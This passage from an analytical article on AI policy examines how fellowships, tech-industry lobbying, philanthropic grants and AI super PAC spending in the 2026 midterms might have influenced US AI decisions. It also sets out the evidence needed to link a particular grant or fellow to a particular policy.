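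The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in an early 2026 job advertisement that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and would add 35 that year, its largest group yet. In July it was still recruiting for the executive branch and had created a senior fellowship to advise "senior decision-makers", according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Anyone who applied in July was too late to affect the June decisions. A recruitment notice posted by Rutgers University lists the White House, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon among past placements, but does not show which president the fellows served under.

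One Horizon fellow worked on a subject close to that of the June directive. The fellow, a data scientist, was placed at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, where he studied whether such controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. He then received an offer to continue working in government. His placement is the first place to look for covert influence on the directive, because export control is an unusual specialism and he had linked it to AI risk before the government did.

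The link is still weak. The Examiner does not report whether he took the offer, was at the bureau in June 2026, or saw Lutnick's letter before it went out. An official who sympathised with the advocates would also have had little reason to propose an order that shut down Anthropic's best models, because Matheny had served on the trust that oversees the company.

Agencies do not have to report staff on loan under the 1970 law to the government's central personnel office, so missing names prove little. Cruz complained about this in 2024 in letters that the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* summarises. Buchanan pointed out that Trump has used the same law to hire AI experts. A funded fellow, or someone whose salary came from a technology company's founder, could therefore have worked near the June decisions without appearing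 on any public list.

### The industry's money and access

Money made in the technology industry had paid for government staff before Bordelon wrote about Open Philanthropy. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, invests heavily in AI. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how his philanthropic organisation indirectly paid the chief of staff of Biden's White House science office. The organisation had similar arrangements for others in that office. Axios reported that technology executives had helped to fund dozens of science jobs in the Biden administration. Cruz investigated Schmidt's and Moskovitz's money together and treated both as the technology industry buying influence, whereas later critics of the advocates usually mention only Moskovitz.

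The industry also has far more lobbyists. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That one-year sum is almost twice the total of the six gifts to RAND. Horizon pays its fellows between $78,000 and $190,000 or more, so salaries for all 35 of its new fellows would cost roughly $3 million to $7 million a year. The lobbying figure also covers taxes, antitrust, privacy and other issues, and it comes from the year before AI became a leading subject in Congress, so it measures the companies' general capacity to reach officials rather than their spending to prevent AI regulation.

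The advocates' largest known sum was a gift of cryptocurrency. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writes that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million in 2024 to work on existential risk from AI. He cites a March 2024 article by Bordelon, which put the figure at $665 million and described the money as a crypto war chest. Thorstad may have given the year of the article rather than the year of the gift. Cryptocurrency can also lose much of its value before the recipient sells it, so the reported figure does not show how much the institute could spend.

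Even if the institute had the full $665 million, comparing it with $69 million of lobbying would be a mistake, because the $665 million is a reserve and the $69 million is one year's spending. If the institute spent 5% of the reserve each year, it would have about $33 million annually for all its work, including research and grants. That is still a lot for an advocacy group, and it weakens the claim that the advocates were penniless outsiders.

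Spending totals don't measure personal access. Sacks telephoned Trump on the morning of the planned signing in May, and he needed no lobbying budget to do it. As far as the public record shows, campaign groups had no comparable way to reach the president at short notice. The companies' advantage was probably greater in the White House than in Congress, because a well-informed fellow can be useful to a busy senator but has no standing with a president who takes calls from people he knows.

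### The elections of 2026

The two sides were more evenly matched in the midterms. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, supports candidates who favour light regulation and federal preemption of state laws. Public First followed a few months later to support stricter rules. Each has one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats. NDTV Profit reports both groups' spending and results, but the figures for Public First come from the group itself.

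| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Dario Amodei and other AI safety advocates | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Winners among the candidates it backed for Congress | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Primary of Alex Bores in New York | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

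*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a separate tracker, run by the writer Molly White, that found only $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' totals may be higher partly because they include other contests, such as the Florida governor's race, on which Leading the Future spent $2 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not go to elections. By any of these counts, advocates of regulation could match the industry's main election network, and by NDTV Profit's figures they outspent it.

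Leading the Future's much higher win rate depends mostly on which candidates it chose to back. In the general election it spent about $10 million, largely on safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed federal election records a few days before the vote and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. As an invented example, suppose 40 of a group's 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning and the other eight had an even chance. The group should expect 42 winners even if its money changed no votes. Leading the Future had 41, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published its report.

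Democrats also won heavily that year, and most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Leading the Future's most expensive competitive race in the general election was the South Carolina Senate race, where its affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". A group that had backed only Democrats in the closest races would have looked very effective, however much it spent.

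Public First's results have a similar problem. Its winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Both were committed to regulation before the group existed, so its money did not give them their opinions, though it might have influenced who holds office by helping them reach Congress. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who narrowly survived a primary with the group's help, is a better example of possible influence. The race was close enough that the money could have decided it, but so could many other things.

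The Bores race is weak evidence of what money can do. Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and he lost even though his supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents did. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated an author of AI rules but did not get an opponent of them elected. The attack on Bores also cost the group donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

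Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the election, nearly four times the two networks' combined reported spending.

November's election results cannot have caused decisions that officials made between April and July. Expectations of campaign spending could have influenced those decisions, since Leading the Future had announced $140 million in commitments from donors, and politicians knew that such groups punish their opponents. But fear of that money would have discouraged oversight, the opposite of what happened. Fear of Public First could have encouraged oversight, but that group was trying to elect members of Congress, and Congress made none of these decisions. Election spending could have influenced the White House only through Trump's worries about his party's prospects, and no one involved has attributed the order or the directive to such worries.

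The elections will matter more for what Congress does next. Even if a bill's supporters and opponents spend the same amount, the opponents have an advantage, because the bill must pass both houses and avoid a veto, and they can stop it at any of those steps.

### Linking a grant or a fellow to a decision

Access means a group can put its case to an official who makes decisions. Agreement means the official wants what the group wants, perhaps for unrelated reasons. Influence means the official acted differently because of the group. Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship, accepted Leading the Future's help and then publicly supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. The group presumably had access to him, but it had neither his agreement nor influence over him on that issue.

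A funded person's presence in the right office does not prove influence, though critics often treat it as proof. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office when he introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025, a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports, but so do national-security conservatives with no interest in effective altruism. The Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill and received no answer. A draft in the fellow's handwriting would help to settle the question, but evidence of what Banks wanted before the fellow arrived would be more useful. If he was already planning such a bill, the fellow may have improved its wording without changing its purpose. Researchers could also compare Banks with similar senators who had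 no fellow.

Cruz argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, seemed to have helped shape federal guidelines on preventing the misuse of frontier models, because the guidelines cite the group several times. The citations show that the drafters had read the group's work, but not whether it changed what they recommended, since drafters also cite research that supports what they already intended to write. Successive drafts would be better evidence, particularly if a recommendation first appeared after the group had commented and the drafters gave that comment as the reason in their replies.

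Anyone who claims that Open Philanthropy's grant to RAND produced a clause in Biden's order has to show both that RAND's staff would not have done the work without the money and that the White House would not have written the clause without RAND. Good evidence supports the second claim for at least part of section 4. RAND's budgets and its plans from before April 2023 would help test the first, by showing whether the grant created the team or only enlarged it.

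Tracing the June directive to outside money would first require identifying a person who links the two. The agreements under which agencies borrow staff list the employee, the office and the dates, and the Examiner obtained Buchanan's through a freedom of information request. A similar request to the Commerce Department could show whether anyone on an outside organisation's payroll was working on export controls in June 2026. If someone was, the next step would be to request the drafts of Lutnick's letter and the names of the people who commented on them.
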